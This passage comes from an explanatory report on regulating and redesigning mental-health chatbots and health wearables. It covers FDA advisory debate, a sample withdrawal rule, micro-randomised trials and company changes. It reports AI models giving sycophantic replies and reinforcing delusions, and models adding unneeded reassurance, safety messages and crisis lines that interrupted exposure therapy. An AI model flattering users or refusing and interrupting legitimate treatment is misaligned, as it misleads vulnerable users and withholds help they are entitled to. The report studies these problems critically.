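FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records several speakers' arguments that the current line between wellness products and medical devices is in the wrong place. Sneha Dave, who runs the charity Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because many young people already rely on them for mental health support. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said that wellness and medical products overlap and that a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Device status would require evidence before release and reports of serious injuries afterwards, and it would let the FDA order a recall.

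Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, maker of the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that people turn to AI because they can't get other help, and that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk products. Slingshot has an obvious interest in this view, but his point about access is fair. If device rules made it risky for a chatbot to discuss distress at all, a company might train it to refuse, which could leave some people with nobody to talk to. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition.

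There are also practical objections, some from people who want strict rules. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that companies could use FDA authorisation to defend themselves when harmed customers sought redress.

The disagreement is largely about whether a product's use or its maker's claims should decide if it counts as a medical device. A company could avoid a rule based on claims by choosing its words carefully, but a rule based on use could cover search engines and online diaries, since distressed people use those too. Without settling this question or requiring approval before release, lawmakers could make companies report serious harm from any chatbot with more than a certain number of users. That would at least produce comparable counts, although calculating rates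 of harm would still require a denominator.

### A stopping rule

A company also needs to decide before release what would make it restrict or withdraw its product. Without such a rule, the company can easily carry on despite early warnings, as happened with Tessa and with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

The following rule is an example for a mental health chatbot with about 100,000 users. A developer would need to adjust the numbers.

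| Signal | Period | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission that the chatbot may have contributed to | Start within one working day | Review the conversations; switch off the feature involved if the same fault can be reproduced | Clinical safety lead |
| 18 or more unsafe replies in a random sample of 1,000 from sensitive conversations | One week | Review; restrict the chatbot for the affected group if it happens again the next week | Clinical safety lead |
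| More deterioration than in the comparison group, with a confidence interval that excludes zero | Every three months | Stop accepting new users at risk and warn existing ones | Independent board |
| A serious fault that nobody can fix or isolate, or extra deterioration that persists after a fix | Next three-monthly check | Withdraw | Independent board |

The threshold of 18 is based on a normal rate of about 1% unsafe replies to distressed users, or about 10 in a weekly sample of 1,000. At that rate, chance would produce 18 or more in about 1.4% of weeks, which is less than one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the check would have about a 70% chance of detecting it in any given week and about a 91% chance within two weeks. Reading the sample takes a clinician about two days a week, at a minute per reply.

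The definition of an unsafe reply has to stay the same, and so should the reviewers, as far as possible. Experts whom OpenAI asked to judge its models' replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a stricter new reviewer could trigger the rule even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

For the third signal, the company needs a comparison group, such as randomly chosen people who wait three months for access. Each group may need more than 1,000 people. As in a trial, the company should question everyone in both groups, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Checking four times a year makes it more likely that a chance result will trigger the rule, but the company can lift a needless restriction more easily than it can undo harm it missed.

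The clinical safety lead should be able to restrict the chatbot at any hour without anyone else's permission, including that of people responsible for sales. Restarting it should be harder than stopping it, so the independent board should have to approve a restart. The board should include a clinician and someone who has had the target condition, and neither should own shares in the company. User ratings shouldn't count as evidence against a safety signal.

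Withdrawing a product can also harm users. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot whose maker shut it down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on other chatbots. Unless a product poses an immediate danger, a company should give users notice and help them find other support before shutting it down.

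## Changing the design and checking that the change helps

A developer who finds that a tool harms people can often keep it and change the part that helps keep the condition going. For instance, the developer can make an alert draw less attention to a symptom, or stop a chatbot from rewarding repeated questions. Strong evidence supports few of these changes, and some cause harm themselves, so a redesign needs testing as much as the original did.

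### Changing alerts and scores

The simplest change is to record silently. If a watch stores a fast pulse without buzzing, the loop may never start. The Australian insomnia trial comes closest to testing this, because its control group wore trackers with the sleep data hidden. Their insomnia improved, but less than that of the people who got guided feedback. A watch should still alert the wearer to a reading that calls for medical care, such as a possible irregular heart rhythm.

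Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alerts, which matter a great deal in the break-even calculation for panic alerts. But a developer can raise it too far. *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that sent short mindfulness exercises and encouraging messages to people giving up smoking. Its sensors were supposed to detect moments of distress, but the threshold was so strict that only 6 of about 700 mood ratings followed a detected moment.

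Uncertain wording targets the next step of the loop, the wearer's interpretation. Instead of "You are stressed", a device could say "Your pulse has been higher than usual for ten minutes, which can happen with coffee, excitement or stress", which leaves the cause open. In the experiment that labelled the same skin reading as "stressed" or "engaged", the label changed how people judged their own feelings. That suggests wording matters, but the experiment didn't include an uncertain label.

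Current labels also depend on the manufacturer. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes the stress scales used by Huawei and Garmin. A score of 55 is "normal" on Huawei's scale and "medium stress" on Garmin's. The two scores may not measure quite the same thing, but a worried user will probably react to the label.

Explaining a score may help people who can't interpret it alone. Ding and colleagues interviewed 17 Chinese users, many of whom didn't know enough to make sense of their stress data. In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a four-week pilot in which seven students could mark events such as meetings on charts of their heart data. One student noticed that their stress fell as meetings went on, and tried positive self-talk beforehand.

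Seven students are too few to show whether this lowers stress, and the charts could also mislead users. Heart-rate variability, which the tool uses as a sign of relaxation, fell after mindfulness exercises. A user who trusted the chart might give up an exercise that was helping.

### Changing what a chatbot does

The way to interrupt a cycle of repeated reassurance is to change the chatbot's response. When the man with OCD who fears he has hit a cyclist asks his fourth question, the chatbot could point out the pattern without treating him as foolish: "You've asked this in several ways tonight, and each answer has helped for only a few minutes. I don't think another one would help for longer. Could you leave the question for ten minutes and see what happens to the fear?"

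The idea of withholding reassurance comes from exposure and response prevention, but therapists prepare patients for it and choose the pace. In the SIM-VAIL simulations, one safer reply made the chatbot's later replies safer too, which is encouraging but doesn't show how a person with OCD would feel. The chatbot also has to recognise a new question. If someone's tenth message about a headache mentions sudden loss of vision, the chatbot should give urgent medical advice instead of commenting on their need for reassurance.

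Another change is to prompt people to contact someone they know, which works against withdrawal. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) reports on an app that did this for 25 people waiting for psychotherapy. When their answers to short surveys met set criteria, the app encouraged them to turn to their own friends and family, sending 377 prompts over 18 days. A study this small can show whether the approach is practical, but not whether it prevents deterioration.

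The evidence for the remaining changes is mostly indirect.

| Change | How it might break the loop | Closest evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and time limits | Protects sleep and leaves time for other people | Loneliness fell slightly more among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks than for one day, but most had used them for productivity | The limit cuts someone off in the middle of a crisis |
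| Prompting contact with people | Replaces withdrawal with company | Loneliness fell faster with the Flourish app, which encouraged contact among other things | Someone with nobody to call feels worse |
| Handing over to a human | Brings in a person who can notice deterioration | Staff stepped in 28 times in the Therabot trial, which had no unsupervised version for comparison | Nobody is available, or the user learns to hide distress |
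| Screening people out | Keeps the tool away from people whose condition it would feed | Tessa's screening questionnaire misses many people with purging disorder | The screen misses people, or turns them away with nowhere to go |

### Randomising each prompt

An ordinary trial compares people who have a tool with people who don't, whereas a micro-randomised trial compares moments when an app sends a prompt with moments when it doesn't. Each time the app could send a prompt, it randomly sends or withholds one, then asks the same question a few minutes later in either case. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that this often happens several times a day, so researchers can measure a prompt's short-term effect and see how it changes with circumstances.

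Suppose an app sends one user a prompt at five of ten moments and withholds it at the other five. Fifteen minutes after each moment, it asks the user to rate their anxiety from 0 to 10. The ratings are 5, 6, 4, 7 and 3 after the sent prompts, and 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 after the withheld prompts.

effect of a prompt = 5.0 − 4.0 = +1.0

The prompts seem to have raised this user's anxiety by a point, but with ten ratings the difference could easily be due to chance. Now suppose 40 users give 50 ratings each, and the app also asks how they feel just before it decides whether to send the prompt.

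| State before the decision | Moments | Average anxiety, prompt sent | Average anxiety, prompt withheld | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,500 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| Anxious | 500 | 5.6 | 6.2 | −0.6 |
| All | 2,000 | 3.95 | 3.80 | +0.15 |

On average the prompts do slight harm, but they help people who are already anxious. The developer could send them only to users who are anxious at the time. The app has to record how anxious the user is before it randomises whether to send a prompt, because the prompt could otherwise change the anxiety level that researchers use to classify each moment.

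Stressful moments are rarer than calm ones, so randomising every moment the same way might produce too few prompts during stress. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) addresses this by randomising separately within stressed and unstressed moments. Researchers can also randomise the trigger. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, the plan for a trial of the chatbot Wysa in people with chronic pain, notes that a trial can vary the criteria for sending a prompt, which would be a direct way to test a higher threshold.

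### What trials of prompts have found

In their trial, Vinci and colleagues randomly sent or withheld each exercise prompt. In the second of two weeks, negative feelings such as anxiety and irritability averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt was sent and 2.07 after one was withheld. This small benefit was the only significant result among 27 comparisons (nine outcomes in three overlapping periods). It comes from the 16 of 38 participants who wore the sensors and did most of the exercises. People who found the prompts annoying had probably stopped by then. Because the detector missed distress, the result applies mainly to moments the sensors classed as calm.

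*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) tested whether prompts to relieve stress work better when a sensor times them. In the first trial, 60 people breathed slowly for a minute whenever their phone prompted them. Some prompts followed a drop in heart-rate variability that movement didn't explain, and others came at random. Perceived stress fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, regardless of what had triggered the prompt. In a second trial with 50 people, it fell by 0.07 points, whether they focused on their breath or on an object.

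Neither trial had moments when the app withheld the exercise, so some of the fall may come from answering the same questions twice. The trials also excluded people with mental disorders. Still, the result gives developers a reason to stop telling users that a watch has detected stress, since an invitation to breathe for a minute may work equally well at a random time. Sensor-triggered prompts raised heart-rate variability more than randomly timed ones, though this may be because it was already low and had more room to recover.

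A prompt's content may matter more. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports that stress rose slightly, by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, after people were given control content. In a later phase, stress fell by 0.39 points after randomly chosen exercises and by 0.64 after exercises matched to the person and their situation.

A much larger trial gives the clearest sign that the same prompts can both help and harm. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) followed 1,565 doctors in their first year of training for six months. Each week, an app randomly assigned each doctor to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages.

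Messages raised a doctor's mood the next week by 0.19 points after a week in which it averaged 3, but lowered it by 0.12 after a week in which it averaged 9. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending messages only when the previous week's average was below 7. The median was 7.3, so that rule would withhold messages more than half the time. These effects are small, and the messages had no detectable effect on longer-term mental health. The harm is still plausible, because one of the messages told doctors how far the average trainee's mood drops after the year begins, which is unlikely to improve the mood of someone who feels fine.

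A micro-randomised trial can also be misleading when short-term relief helps maintain the condition. If researchers randomised whether a chatbot reassured people with OCD each time they asked, anxiety would probably be lower fifteen minutes after a reassuring reply, and reassurance would look like the better design. To detect this kind of harm, researchers need to randomise people to different versions of the chatbot and count how often they ask for reassurance over the following weeks.

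### When a safeguard interrupts treatment

Some safeguards make a chatbot worse at treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as therapists on two tasks. In the first, the models replied to 250 excerpts from synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the fear until they learn they can bear it. The second task had 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring, in which a client challenges an unhelpful thought and replaces it with a more balanced one. It also included 29 altered versions of these exercises that began with more distressing statements, such as thoughts of self-harm. Three other models judged the replies.

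In the exposure task, the models often tried to calm the patient when the treatment required the patient to continue the exercise. They told patients to feel their feet on the floor or breathe slowly, and three of the four models said "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of replies. When one patient recalled being held hostage, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told them to follow instructions from the authorities at the scene. The judges also flagged 274 cases of models giving crisis lines or emergency advice during an exercise, 139 from Gemini and 2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The counts seem to be of individual judgments, so one reply could count up to three times.

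Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, so an empathy rating would have missed the problem. Three of the models averaged 0.75 to 0.83 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness on routine excerpts, but 0.22 to 0.33 on those labelled as imminent risk. The paper gives two conflicting figures for Sonnet for imminent-risk excerpts, 0.72 and 0.33.

The results for cognitive restructuring were different. Gemini and Qwen 3.5 122B were almost unaffected by the distressing statements. GPT-OSS-20B completed 71% of the altered exercises, compared with 92% of the originals. Sonnet usually finished the exercise, but at least one judge flagged an unnecessary safety message in 31% of the altered exercises, compared with 0.7% of the originals.

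The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A model labeled only six excerpts as imminent risk, and one of those was the hostage memory, which described no present danger. No clinician rated the replies. The judging models disagreed widely about what was appropriate, and their agreement on false reassurance was no better than chance. Suhas and colleagues also didn't compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so they can't show that the training caused these patterns.

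Some of the supposed failures may be good practice. If a client mentions thoughts of self-harm for the first time during an exercise about housework, a therapist should ask about them. Sonnet lost points for doing something similar, while Gemini and Qwen scored well without raising the subject. The study still shows that a reply suited to a general chatbot can disrupt a specific treatment. A company that offers exposure therapy needs clinicians to write and test its safety rules for that setting.

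### Crisis messages that appear too often

A general chatbot has a similar problem when it gives out a crisis number at the first mention of death or despair. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger of suicide, and the chatbot flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will give the number to 1,350 people in danger and to nearly 10,000 who aren't.

For most of the 10,000, an unneeded phone number is a minor annoyance. It could do more harm to someone with OCD who has unwanted thoughts of hurting themselves, because it implies that the thought is a real emergency, and that interpretation maintains their fear. A grieving person may feel dismissed and stop confiding. A suicidal person may learn to avoid the words that trigger the number.

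Removing crisis-line messages would be a mistake, because missing a real crisis is much worse than sending a needless message. If the user's words are ambiguous, it may be better for the chatbot to ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and then match its response to the answer. When the danger is clear, it should give the crisis-line number at once and stay in the conversation. A developer can test the current and revised versions with simulated users, some in danger and others grieving or having intrusive thoughts, but only a trial can measure whether real users then call for help.

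### When a companion changes or disappears

Changes made for safety can also hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 of them. In one case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users protested that they had lost a friend or companion.

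For 19 of the cases, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software classified each post for signs of distress. The researchers compared the level of distress after each change with the level predicted from earlier trends and three unrelated forums.

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would do so afterwards. The interval for the rise in suicidal thoughts just included zero. These averages combine very different events, so they don't show how users reacted to losing GPT-4o in particular.

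Reactions were worse when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% more after these changes than after others (interval about 10% to 91%). The odds of loneliness rose by 49% more when companies offered no practical help with the transition than when they did. Companies offered such help with only 8 of the 30 changes. Inflection, for example, let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations.

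These figures describe posts and may exaggerate what happened to people. Upset users have more reason to post after a change, and the study required a documented backlash for most cases. The classifiers rely on word patterns, so they may confuse mourning a companion's "death" with suicidal thoughts. The increases in several kinds of distress tended to fade within the two weeks.

A company therefore has to weigh a brief rise in distress against the harm of leaving the product unchanged. Letting people keep using an old model may soften the loss, but it makes little sense if the model was reinforcing delusions. Warning users in advance is easier to justify. Do and colleagues found no clear link between warning and users' immediate reaction, but they cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew an AI interaction was about to end.

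### Training for approval, and what companies have changed

Many of these redesigns will please users less at first. The man with OCD would probably give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that refused to answer his fifth question, so training the next version on users' ratings could gradually undo the change. A developer could leave these ratings out of training, or ask users the next day whether the conversation had helped. A next-day rating would be little help in the case of someone with a delusion, who may be just as pleased by then.

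OpenAI has acknowledged this conflict. After withdrawing its sycophantic update in 2025, it said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. In October 2025 it said it had added reminders to take breaks and included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. It also estimated that unsuitable replies in sensitive conversations had become 65% to 80% less common, though this doesn't show that users fared better. In the 2026 DelusionEval results, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours much less often than GPT-4o, which supports the claim that replies improved.

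OpenAI also began routing some emotional conversations to different models, and Do and colleagues report complaints that this interrupted established conversations. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, and it limited these users to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. The ban removes the risk that open-ended chats pose to teenagers who comply, but some users found the loss very distressing.

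### A sequence for redesign

1. Find the step. Suppose that wearers of a stress-tracking watch often check their pulse repeatedly after an alert, and say in interviews that the word "stressed" frightened them. The alert is then probably strengthening the interpretation.
2. Change one thing. The developer rewrites the message and leaves the threshold alone. If both changed at once, nobody could tell which had helped.
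3. Retest. A micro-randomised trial can compare anxiety after the old message, the new message and no message. The developer should then randomly assign people to the old watch, the new watch or no watch for several months, and follow up those who stop wearing it.
4. Compare harm and benefit. Say that each group has 1,000 people. With the old message, 300 improve and 80 deteriorate. With the new one, 290 improve and 50 deteriorate. The loss of 10 improvements could easily be chance, while the 30 fewer deteriorations are unlikely to be, so the new message is better. If 40 people deteriorate without a watch, the new version may still be doing some harm, and the developer should look for the next step to change.
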